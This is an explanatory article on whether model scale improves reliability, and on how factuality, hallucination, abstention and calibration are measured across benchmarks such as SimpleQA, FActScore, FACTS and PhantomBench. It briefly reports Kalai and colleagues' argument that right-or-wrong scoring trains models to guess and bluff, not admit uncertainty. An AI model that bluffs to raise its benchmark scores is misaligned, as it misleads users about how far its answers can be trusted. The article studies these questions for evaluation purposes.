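# Does scale make AI models reliable, or does it depend on the task? How factuality and calibration are measured

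## Reliability, factuality and calibration: what is being asked

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data and used for many different tasks. The best-known ones are language models, which produce text. Over the past several years, developers have built bigger models and trained them on more data. The bigger models make fewer mistakes on most tests, but how many fewer depends heavily on the test. Anyone who relies on these models needs to know whether increasing their size makes them more reliable on every task, or whether each task needs its own check.

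Increasing a model's size can help much more on one task than on another. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which share a design but have 116.8 billion and 20.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model scored 92.5% and the smaller 91.7% on AIME 2025, a set of hard competition problems in mathematics. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the larger model answered 16.8% correctly, about two and a half times the smaller model's 6.7%.

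OpenAI attributes both models' strong mathematics scores to the long working they produce before answering. The smaller model averages more than 20,000 tokens (pieces of words) per AIME problem. The models achieved those scores at the highest of three reasoning settings. At the lowest setting, where the working is much shorter, the larger model scores 50.4% and the smaller 37.1%, so the gap between them grows from less than one point to 13.

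### The terms

Scale means the number of parameters in a model and the amount of data and computation used to train it. As any of these grows, the model's loss (roughly, how badly it predicts the next piece of text) tends to fall smoothly along a power law, with each doubling cutting the loss by the same proportion. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) describes this pattern and adds a newer kind of scale, the computation a model uses while it answers, of which the AIME settings above are an example. Because loss is an average over a great deal of text, it can fall smoothly while performance improves greatly on one task and not at all on another.

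The first stage of training produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, using examples of good answers, ratings from people, or reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. Post-training can change how often a model declines to answer, or how confident its wording sounds, without adding parameters.

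Reliability is a broad term for being right, being consistent, and signalling when an answer is likely to be wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses it more narrowly. The paper borrows from aviation and nuclear engineering and leaves accuracy out of its reliability measures, because two systems can be equally accurate while one always fails on the same tasks and the other fails at random. Users can learn which tasks not to give the first system, but they can't predict which tasks the second will fail.

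Factuality concerns whether a model's statements about the world are true. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that the model presents as fact. Many mistakes are not hallucinations, and *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) proposes a practical test for computer code. An error is ordinary if a perfect debugger could fix the program without changing what it depends on. A real sorting method with one wrong boundary passes this test, because the fix is a small correction. Code that imports a software package that was never published is a hallucination, because debugging cannot make the package exist. Any hallucination rate should also specify whether it is a share of all questions or only of attempted ones, because the two figures can be very different.

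Abstention means declining to answer or saying "I don't know". It is the correct response to a request to use a nonexistent package. On ordinary questions, a model that abstains more makes fewer false statements but may also give fewer right answers.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Several formulas measure the size of the mismatch. Discrimination is a separate property, defined as how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that gives every answer 70% confidence and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check.

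### Four places a gain can come from

If a larger model scores ten points higher than a smaller one, it may simply be better at everything. Scores should then rise together on tasks that have little in common, and models should keep roughly the same order from task to task. The gpt-oss pair doesn't fit this explanation well. The larger model clearly leads on SimpleQA, but the two had the same overall hallucination rate when Dasu and colleagues gave them impossible programming requests.

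The task may be responsible instead. Some tests are at a difficulty where a modest improvement in the model turns many wrong answers into right ones, while others are so easy or so hard that scores barely change. If so, the same tests should show large gains in one model family after another, at least among families that start from about the same level.

A third possibility is model-task interaction, the part of a score that neither the model's average ability nor the task's average difficulty explains. Its clearest sign is a reversal, where one model beats another on one task and loses to it on a second, by larger margins than chance would explain. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, examined the answers of 1,348 language models to 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Two of the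 models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, are both 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, and their totals differed by only seven correct answers. OpenBuddy did better on questions about the order of adjectives, and Smaug did better on logic puzzles about three objects. Size cannot explain this difference because the models are the same size. However, the example was hand-picked from about 900,000 possible pairs of models, and some reversals would appear among that many pairs by chance.

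Finally, the gain may come from the measurement. The test for this is to keep the models and the questions fixed and change only how the answers are collected or scored. *From Small to Large* (2026) did so with medical questions and six pairs of models, each pair from one provider. The larger models led by 8.7 points on average when they chose from a list of options and by 13.4 points without the list. (Removing the options also makes the questions harder, so this comparison does not wholly separate measurement from task.)

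A flaw in a test can also make its scores misleading. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, found that the correct option came first in all 817 questions of a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Always picking the first option would have earned a perfect score, but after Shen shuffled the options, the same strategy earned 24.8%. On the unshuffled version, a change in a model's tendency to pick the first option would have looked like a change in its truthfulness.

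An interaction can be hard to distinguish from an effect of measurement. In the data of Luo and colleagues, two variants of one Mistral model had nearly equal scores on a task about humorous misspellings. One scored about 30 points higher on questions where the correct answer was A, and the other scored about 35 points higher where it was C. Without the answer letters, this would look like a difference in ability. Across four benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions), this grouping by correct answer was stronger when the researchers scored the option's label than when they scored its text.

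Evaluators also have to choose what a score stands for. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of statistical guidance from the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on the particular questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. A claim that larger models are more reliable is usually about the wider population.

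### A formula with ability and difficulty

The simplest model that contains both ability and difficulty comes from test theory, the branch of statistics that deals with exams. It carries the name of Georg Rasch, who published it in 1960:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

The chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance is 50%. As ability rises, the chance increases along an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and nearly flat close to 0% and 100%.

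Now let a model's ability rise from 1 to 3 and apply the formula to three questions.

| Difficulty | Success at ability 1 | Success at ability 3 | Gain in points | Fall in errors | Success grows by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 95% | 22 | 82% | 1.3 |
| 2 | 27% | 73% | 46 | 63% | 2.7 |
| 5 | 2% | 12% | 10 | 10% | 6.6 |

The change in the model is identical in every row. The medium question shows the largest improvement in percentage points, the easy question shows the largest share of errors removed, and the hard question shows the largest relative increase in the success rate. So the size of a raw gain cannot by itself show which question the model improved on most.

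This makes some apparent interactions doubtful. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tested models that read images as well as text on puzzles about objects made of blocks. As model size increased, the Qwen3.5 family gained 42 points on one task and 6.4 on another, while the Gemma 4 family gained 5.4 and 26.8 points on the same two. Size may affect the two families differently, but the Rasch formula, which has no interaction, can produce much the same swap. If two tasks have difficulties of 0 and 3, a family whose ability rises from −1 to 1 gains 46 points on the first task and 10 on the second. A family whose ability rises from 2 to 4 gains 10 and 46, because it was already close to the maximum score on the first task. Choosing between the two explanations requires the starting scores as well as the gains.

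Odds give a fairer comparison than percentage points. The odds of success are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and under the formula a given rise in ability multiplies them by the same factor on every question (about 7.4 in the table). In the gpt-oss pair, the larger model's odds are 1.1 times the smaller model's on AIME and 2.8 times on SimpleQA, so difficulty alone does not explain the different gains. This is only a rough check, because the formula describes single questions and a benchmark mixes easy ones with hard ones. A few AIME problems that neither model can solve would be enough to hold both scores near 92%.

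Dasu and colleagues provide a stronger case. They tested 17 models with between 6.7 and 671 billion parameters on programming requests. Some requests asked for something impossible in principle, such as an algorithm that would break a proven limit. Models with at most 7 billion parameters hallucinated in 84% of their responses to these, compared with 32% for models with at least 80 billion. Other requests involved plausible software that does not exist, and there the rate fell only from 88% to 61%. The small models had similar rates on both kinds of request, so a floor or ceiling effect cannot explain much of the difference. The drop from 84% to 32% cuts the odds of hallucination by a factor of 11. The same factor would have cut the rate for nonexistent software to about 40%. The remaining 21 percentage points look like an interaction, in which whatever came with size helped more with impossible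 requests than with nonexistent software. One plausible reason is that a model can work out from general principles that an algorithm is impossible, but not whether someone has published a package under a given name.

Statisticians can write such effects into the formula. Luo and colleagues place each model and question on a map and subtract the distance between them from the model's advantage, so that a model does better than its average on questions near it. The Many-Facet Rasch Model, which *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) describes, adds terms for parts of the measurement, such as how strict the grader is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applies the basic idea to whole benchmarks. It puts model capabilities and benchmark difficulties on a single scale, so that models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

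### Three changes that share the name "scale"

All of this concerns how a larger model's gain over a smaller one divides. In practice, a "larger" model often differs in several ways at once. It may have more parameters, have been trained on more data, or be a newer product with different post-training.

Even the gpt-oss pair, a cleaner comparison than most, mixes the first two. OpenAI gave both models the same kind of post-training, but the larger one took 2.1 million hours of training on H100 chips, almost ten times as many as the smaller. The difference in size depends on which parameters are counted, because both models use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the network. The larger model has 5.6 times as many total parameters but only 1.4 times as many active ones (5.1 billion against 3.6 billion). Since the computation per token differs so little, most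 of the extra hours probably went into more training text. The larger model's lead on SimpleQA could then come from more capacity to store facts, more training text, or both.

Post-training can matter more than size. *TelecomGPT-R1* (2026) tested models of 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters on telecommunications problems, before and after training for that field. Without the special training, going from 4 to 27 billion parameters raised average accuracy from 52.9% to 64.2%. With it, the smallest model reached 79.8%, which is 15.6 points above the largest model without it. The larger model still scored higher when both had the same training, but someone who compared models without knowing how they were trained might have concluded that size does harm.

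On the seven sets of decision questions in *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026), accuracy within the Qwen3.5 family rises from 48.9% at 0.8 billion parameters to 76.8% at 4 billion and 86.5% at 27 billion. Gemma 4, from another developer, reaches 87.8% with 12 billion. Size has the largest effect on accuracy up to a few billion parameters, but beyond about 12 billion the choice of family matters as much.

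Settings can also distort comparisons between model sizes. In one comparison in *From Small to Large*, the larger Qwen model led the smaller by only 1.4 points on multiple-choice questions when the smaller ran with its reasoning mode on and the larger with it off. With the mode off for both, the lead was 4.3 points.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, used published scores of models with known sizes and release dates to estimate how much scores rise with release date at a fixed number of parameters. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, the gain was about two points a month, or about 24 points a year. On SimpleQA it was 0.03 points a month, or less than half a point a year, which is indistinguishable from zero. The SimpleQA estimate is fragile because it rests on only ten models, but the difference between the two tests is large. Better training methods seem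 to raise reasoning scores without any growth in the model, but to do little for the recall of facts.

Newer products need not be larger or even take more computation to train. Epoch AI's own summary of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that developers need around six times less training computation each year to reach the same capability. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores rose almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before. This acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning. A chart of hallucination rates by release date combines the effects of all these trends with those of any increase in model size.

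A study can separate the effect of model size from the effect of post-training by varying one at a time. To measure the effect of size, it needs models with the same data and post-training but different parameter counts. To measure the effect of post-training, it can compare a base model with the assistant that the developer made from it. Comparing this year's product with last year's isolates neither effect. Outsiders also cannot rank most of the leading commercial models by size, because the companies do not publish parameter counts.

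## How factual accuracy is scored

Even a clean comparison between a large model and a small one depends on how their answers are scored. Tests of factual accuracy differ in what they count as an error and whether they penalize abstaining.

### Short questions with one answer

The simplest tests use questions with one short answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 such questions. Paid writers had to make sure that each question had a single answer that would not change over time. They could ask in which city Barack and Michelle Obama met, but not where they met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be right. A second person answered each question without seeing the first answer, and the researchers kept only the questions on which the two agreed.

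The questions also had to be hard, so the writers kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong. Towards the end, the researchers replaced one of the four models with the weaker GPT-3.5. This let in some easier questions so that the test could also measure differences among smaller models.

A language model receives the question, the reference answer and the reply, and labels the reply correct, incorrect or not attempted. A hedged reply still counts as incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies, 100 from each category, and disagreed with the grading model on two.

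To get a single number, they combine the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. The result is an F-score (the harmonic mean of the two shares). With c correct answers, i incorrect ones and n abstentions, it works out as:

F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

Wei and colleagues note that this score encourages a model to guess whenever it is at least 50% sure, but the formula also rewards much less certain guesses. Attempting one more question adds 2 to the bottom of the fraction, and 2 to the top if the answer is right, while abstaining adds 1 to the bottom. Guessing therefore raises the score on average whenever the chance of being right is above about half the current F-score. A model with an F-score of 40% benefits on average from any guess with more than a 20% chance of being right.

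*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cuts SimpleQA to 1,000 questions. The original set was repetitive (119 questions concerned the founding of Colombian municipalities), and about a third of its answers were dates. The researchers removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics and types of answer, and removed or corrected questions whose sources disagreed. Models take the test without web search because they score almost perfectly with it. The test therefore measures only what a model can recall from its parameters.

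### What a hallucination rate is a share of

Suppose two models take the same 100-question test. Model A gets 40 right and 50 wrong, and abstains on 10. Model B gets 40 right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 40.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40/100 = 40% | 40/100 = 40% |
| Wrong answers, out of all questions | 50/100 = 50% | 20/100 = 20% |
| Wrong answers, out of attempted questions | 50/90 = 56% | 20/60 = 33% |
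| Wrong answers, out of questions not answered correctly | 50/60 = 83% | 20/60 = 33% |

Accuracy does not distinguish the models at all, and the gap between their error rates ranges from 22 to 50 points. (B's last two rates agree only because it abstained exactly as often as it was right.)

The number of false answers as a share of all questions shows how many a user should expect per 100 questions. As a share of attempted questions, it shows how far to trust an answer the model gives. Dividing false answers by the number of questions not answered correctly, as the AA-Omniscience benchmark does, measures how often a model gives a false answer instead of abstaining when it lacks the right one. This rate can be high even for a very knowledgeable model. A model with 90 right answers, 9 wrong ones and one abstention would have a hallucination rate of 90%, although only 9 of its 100 replies were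 false.

Two real models come close to this invented pair. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) picked people, businesses, paintings and other entities at random from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and asked 25 models for a 200-word overview of each entity that included three particular facts. A small language model set aside the abstentions, and software then compared each remaining response with a written description of the entity. The software labelled the response "aligned" if the two were similar enough and "hallucinated" if not.

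Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave aligned responses 38.8% of the time. Llama abstained on 31.2% of the questions and hallucinated on 30.0%, while Gemma abstained on only 2.5% and hallucinated on 58.7%. Among the questions each model answered, the hallucination rates were 43.6% for Llama and 60.2% for Gemma, which narrows the gap from 29 percentage points to 17. Hallucinations made up 49% of Llama's non-aligned responses and 96% of Gemma's.

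Both models got about half of the requested facts wrong even in their aligned responses. The similarity filter agreed with human judges only 79% of the time. Robertson and colleagues also compute an accuracy score that gives an abstention one point out of a possible three. Llama scores 28.9% and Gemma 19.5%. The two received almost the same credit for correct facts, so nearly all of Llama's lead comes from abstaining.

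Two models can have nearly the same F-score but differ widely in how often they abstain and how often they are wrong. On SimpleQA Verified, Claude Opus 4 has an F-score of 28.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash has 28.2%. Claude abstained on almost two-thirds of the questions and gave wrong answers to about 16%, while Gemini answered nearly all of them and was wrong on about 69%.

### A penalty for wrong answers

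If a wrong answer and an abstention both earn zero, guessing can never lower a model's score. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". They argue that developers who tune their models to do well on such tests are training them to guess instead of admitting uncertainty.

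Their remedy is to state a confidence target, t, in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The size of the penalty follows from the break-even point. If the model's chance of being right is p, an answer earns on average:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is better than abstaining when its expected score is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. Both sides contain −pt, which cancels and leaves p > t. So guessing raises the expected score only when the model's confidence, if accurate, is above the target.

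At t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper's text gives 2, which would correspond to a target of two-thirds.) At 80% confidence, the expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so a model should answer. At 60% confidence, it is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should abstain. Model A would score 40 − 150 = −110 and model B 40 − 60 = −20. Both totals are negative because both models are right on less than 75% of the questions they attempt. At t = 0.5, where the penalty is 1 point, A would score −10 and B 20.

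Wei and colleagues had already suggested a fixed penalty for wrong answers on SimpleQA. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions should state the penalty and that the main benchmarks should adopt it. They argue that a few specialised hallucination tests cannot outweigh the many tests that reward bluffing.

Kalai and colleagues accept the objection that any particular target is arbitrary, since a wrong answer does more harm in a hospital than in a pub quiz. They reply that stating the target in advance still allows objective marking. It also allows one model to do best at every target by adjusting how often it abstains. If the penalty for wrong answers were hidden, a cautious model would score best under some penalties and a bold one under others. Vempala, in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, likewise expects the target to vary with the context.

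Kalai and colleagues concede that three categories miss some distinctions. A date that is wrong by a day is penalised as heavily as one that is wrong by a century, and a model can express doubt in many ways besides "I don't know". They argue that three categories are still better than two, because ordinary right-or-wrong marking has no category for doubt. They also think the rule is needed even when models can search the web, because right-or-wrong marking still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing.

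A harder problem is that the score mixes what a model knows with how well it judges its own knowledge. A well-informed but overconfident model could score lower than one that knows little and always abstains. Kalai and colleagues suggest comparing accuracy and error rates across several targets, which would show whether a model becomes more cautious as the target rises. They call this "behavioral calibration" and leave open whether current models have it.

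The penalty also magnifies the effect of mistakes in the test. If 3% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that knows everything will be marked 97% accurate. At t = 0.9, where the penalty for each wrong answer is 9 points, the same model would score 97 − 27 = 70 out of 100. A high target therefore requires a test with very few wrong reference answers.

### Long answers, checked claim by claim

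Success on short questions does not guarantee accuracy in longer texts. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked 16 models for the same facts, both in separate questions and as part of more complex requests. The answers often did not match. A model might give Einstein's year of birth correctly when asked directly but get it wrong when writing about his life.

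A long text usually mixes true and false statements, so marking the whole text right or wrong loses a lot of information. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) instead divides a text into "atomic facts", short sentences that each carry one piece of information. The researchers asked three systems for biographies of 183 people. A language model first split each biography into atomic facts, then human annotators revised the split and checked every relevant fact against English Wikipedia. A biography's score is the share of its facts that Wikipedia supports, and a system's score is the average over the biographies it wrote. ChatGPT scored 58%, and PerplexityAI, which uses web search, scored 72%.

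Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. It finds relevant passages in Wikipedia and uses a language model to judge each fact. Its estimates of a system's overall score were within two percentage points of the human ones.

FActScore measures precision (how much of what a model wrote is true) but not recall (how much of what it should have written is there). A model that gets 9 of 10 facts right scores 90%, while one that gets 32 of 40 right scores 80%, despite giving the reader more than three times as many true facts. The average also excludes prompts that a model declined to answer. ChatGPT declined 14% of prompts, while InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, declined almost none. If ChatGPT mostly declined to write about people it knew little about, declining raised its score.

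The method also treats every fact as equally important and assumes that the reference source is consistent and shows clearly whether each fact is supported. To check these assumptions about the source, Min and colleagues examined 30 PerplexityAI facts that had been labeled unsupported. About a third were not clear factual errors, including opinions copied from Wikipedia, an inconsistency within Wikipedia and mistakes by the annotators.

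Wikipedia covers only some topics, so later methods search the web. SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) uses a language model to split an answer into facts, send search queries for each one and judge whether the results support it. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes several successors. VeriScore extracts only claims that a search could verify, so it avoids counting opinions as errors. VeriFastScore trains a small model to extract and verify all the claims in about one pass. FaStFact reduces searches by first checking, without searching, the claims that the evaluating model is already confident about. It also uses longer passages as evidence because search snippets often leave out the information needed to judge a claim.

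In *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026) object that a flat list of separate facts cannot describe a good answer. Someone who asks which dishes use an ingredient needs only a few good examples, and two answers with different examples can be equally good. An account of how something developed can get every step right but put the steps in the wrong order.

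The GAMUT benchmark has 1,813 questions about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses. For each question, people and a language model wrote a description of a complete answer, and fixed rules turned that description into yes-or-no checks. For example, if the description lists seven suitable dishes, an essential check requires the answer to name any two of them, and less important checks give credit for each dish named.

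A grader decides whether the answer meets each check (1 point), partly meets it (0.5), omits the content (0) or contradicts it (−2). A contradicted check also counts twice in the denominator. An answer that meets six of ten equally important checks and omits four scores 0.6. If it contradicts two of those four instead, it scores (6 − 4)/(6 + 2 + 4), or 0.17. This method penalizes errors in long answers, although the size of the penalty is again a choice. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 14 models, at 58.7%.

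### Answers checked against a document or an image

A test can also avoid deciding what is true in the world by supplying the evidence with the question. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test created at Google with 1,719 prompts, each containing a document, a request, and an instruction to use only the document. The documents average 2,500 tokens and run up to 32,000. Language models judge each response and fail it if it contains even one unsupported claim.

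A model could pass such a test with an answer that contains almost no information. If asked why a company's revenue fell, it could reply that the company "faced challenges", which the document would support. The judges therefore also fail responses that don't properly address the request.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) combines an updated version of this test with three others. FACTS Parametric has 2,104 short questions that models answer from memory. FACTS Search has 1,884 questions that usually require several steps of research, and every model uses the same search engine. FACTS Multimodal has about 1,500 questions about images. The overall score is the average of the four, so a high score on the document test can offset a low score on the memory test.

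For each image question, people listed the essential facts and some additional ones. A response counts as accurate only if it covers the essential facts and doesn't contradict the lists, common knowledge or the image. One response described a mural correctly in all four essential respects but failed because it said the artist's black signature was white. GPT-5 avoided contradictions in 65% of responses, compared with 59% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but covered the essential facts in 60%, compared with 68% for Gemini. Their accuracy was similar, at 44% for GPT-5 and 47% for Gemini.

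Some tests check whether a model reports objects that are not in the picture. CHAIR, a measure from 2018, compares the objects named in a caption with those that people have marked in the image. It gives the share of named objects that are absent and the share of captions that name at least one absent object. Like FActScore, it measures only precision, so a model can lower its error rate by writing shorter captions. POPE, from 2023, uses yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is a fork in the image. Half of the questions concern absent objects, so a model that always answers yes scores 50%. The hardest absent objects to rule out are those that often appear alongside something in the picture, as a fork does with a plate.

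### Questions about things that do not exist

Evaluators need no answer key for invented terms, because the right response is to say that the term is unknown. Jung and Gonen (2026) built more than 60,000 such terms and names from real ones for *PHANTOMBENCH*. They replaced half of the words in technical terms, turning "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". They made names by joining a common pattern to an unrelated word, as in the event "Battle for Wagner". They then discarded every phrase that appeared in a text collection of 2.3 trillion tokens.

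A language model judges whether each response abstains, which includes saying that the thing does not exist. Any other response counts as a hallucination, and the hallucination rate is the share of all questions that get one. Across six models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, the rate was 16.2% when Jung and Gonen asked whether the thing existed and 33.4% when they asked what it meant. The second question implies that the thing has a meaning, and the models often answered as if it did. In one subset, however, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly accepted that 14.3% of the terms existed but supplied a date of origin for only 0.9%.

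The wording of the question can also change which model size looks more reliable. When asked whether a term existed, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model had a slightly lower hallucination rate than the 8-billion-parameter one (10.9% against 14.3%). When asked what the term meant, the larger model had the higher rate (50.9% against 26.4%). In the Qwen 3 family, the hallucination rate for meanings fell from 22.8% at 1.7 billion parameters to 8.0% at 14 billion, then rose to 13.7% at 32 billion.

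Some of these "hallucinations" may be reasonable readings of an unfamiliar phrase. For example, a doctor could sensibly guess the meaning of the invented term "levamisole dermatitis", because levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin. Counting such guesses as errors would inflate the hallucination rate for meanings in particular. On the other hand, Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions and found false information in 17% of them, usually about a related concept. The models that abstained most on invented terms also tended to abstain more on common real ones, so a low hallucination rate partly reflects general caution.

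### Errors in the tests themselves

Wei and colleagues checked SimpleQA's answer key by having a third person answer 1,000 of the questions. The automatic grader marked 56 answers wrong. The grader was mistaken in 15 cases, and in 13 others the person had given an incomplete answer or misread a source. The other 28 came from faults in the dataset, such as ambiguous questions or reputable sources that disagreed, so about 3% of its questions are probably faulty.

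Haas and colleagues later removed 145 of 1,218 questions (12%) because they were ambiguous or had conflicting sources. They had already favoured questions that leading models got wrong, which may explain the higher figure. When a reference answer is wrong, correct responses are marked as errors, so choosing questions that models fail also tends to pick out those with faulty reference answers. FACTS Parametric keeps only questions that five openly available models all failed, but three people then verify each answer, which reduces this risk.

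Nearly correct answers are hard to grade even when the answer key is right. On a SimpleQA question about the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, the original grader rejected an answer that was only 46 away from the official 2,111,578. Haas and colleagues replaced exact numbers with acceptable ranges where approximation made sense, which raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same questions.

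AI graders are much less dependable on long answers than on short ones. Jacovi and colleagues tested seven sets of grading instructions against human judgments of 402 responses. With instructions adapted from SimpleQA, GPT-4o approved almost every response, including 98% of the unsupported ones. It still agreed with people 84% of the time, because people had judged 87% of the responses to be fully supported. With the best instructions, GPT-4o still approved 32% of the unsupported responses.

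Newer graders have not solved this. Cheng and colleagues' figures for their updated judges imply that GPT-5 approves about 32% of unsupported responses and rejects 27% of supported ones. If it erred at these rates for every model, a true 30-point difference between two models would be measured as about 12 points. Graders may also favour text from their own model family, so the document test averages the verdicts of judges from two companies.

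A model may also have seen the questions during training. Since a test of memory measures recall of facts, it is fair for the model to have read a Wikipedia page that contains the fact, but not the question together with its answer. The FACTS tests keep about half of their questions private for this reason. Models may also have read the documents in FACTS Grounding, which come from the web. Jacovi and colleagues reply that the requests are new and that all leading models have trained on web text. The first argument is stronger, because two models trained on the web may not have read the same pages. Writing new questions is a more thorough solution, and the methods behind PhantomBench and KGHaluBench can produce them indefinitely.

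Finally, a benchmark becomes saturated once most models score close to the maximum, and the remaining errors may then reflect mistakes in the answer key more than mistakes by the models. Developers respond by choosing questions that current models fail, but the choice of those models affects the results. Haas and colleagues used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to help select hard questions. On the resulting test, the F-scores of GPT-4o and two newer Claude models were 3.5 to 4.4 points lower than on the original SimpleQA, while the score of o4-mini, which was not used in the selection, was 2.9 points higher. The selection probably lowered the scores of GPT-4o and the Claude models by keeping questions they were especially likely to get wrong.

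## How calibration is scored

Kalai and colleagues' confidence targets test calibration indirectly, through whether a model answers or abstains. Researchers can measure it more directly by recording the model's confidence in each answer and comparing it with whether the answer was right. The result depends on how they obtain the confidence and which formula they use.

### Four ways to get a confidence

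Before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the chosen letter can serve as the model's confidence. Open questions are harder because the same answer can be worded in many ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", which mean the same thing but have different probabilities. Evaluators often average the probabilities of the answer's tokens, but the average also reflects how predictable the wording is. In a variant called P(True), evaluators show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and use the probability of the token for "true". These methods all require token probabilities, which the providers of many commercial models don't share.

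Asking a model to state its confidence as a number works with any model, but models give a few numbers far more often than the rest. Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models for a confidence between 0 and 100 in *Beyond 0–100*, and each model's three most common numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 on 68% of questions and was right on only 79% of those. Changing the scale to 0–20 slightly improved how well every model's numbers separated right from wrong answers.

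A third method is to ask the model the same question many times. Nakkiran and colleagues collected 50 randomly sampled replies to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. They took the largest group as the model's answer and its share of the replies as the model's confidence. If 35 of 50 replies mean Paris, the answer is Paris with 70% confidence.

The fourth method uses a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a model's activations (the numbers its layers compute) whether an answer is right. Training a probe requires access to the activations and a set of answers already marked right or wrong.

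| Method | Access needed | Event the confidence refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Token probabilities | The model writes this option or wording |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | The model judges this answer to be true |
| Stated number | Text only | This answer is correct, if the model takes the question literally |
| Agreement among samples | Text only, but many replies | Another reply would have the same meaning |
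| Trained probe | Activations and marked answers | Whatever the training labels recorded, usually correctness |

How often a model repeats an answer can differ from how likely that answer is to be right. A model that repeats the same misconception in all 50 replies gets a confidence of 100%. The opposite happened when Nakkiran and colleagues let base models reason step by step about school mathematics. The most common answer was almost always right but often led by a small margin, so the models looked underconfident.

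Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, deliberately varied what the model's confidence referred to. Models had to identify a city from a growing list of clues, such as that it is inland, tropical and in Southeast Asia. One prompt asked whether the model's guess was correct, and another asked whether the clues were enough to establish it. If a model guesses Bogor and happens to be right before the clues rule out other cities, the answer to the first question is yes and the answer to the second is no.

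### Three scores, computed on ten answers

Let c be the confidence in an answer, and let z be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), an evaluator sorts N answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width. Each bin contributes the gap between its average confidence and its share of right answers, weighted by the number of answers in it, n:

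ECE = Σ (n/N) × |share right in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (c − z)²

For both, lower is better and 0 is perfect. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

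AUROC = P(c of right answer > c of wrong answer) + ½ × P(tie)

A value of 1 means that confidence separates right from wrong answers perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Suppose a model gives ten answers, of which six are right.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 4 | 0.10 |
| 70% | 4 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 30% | 2 | 0 | 0.30 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.18.

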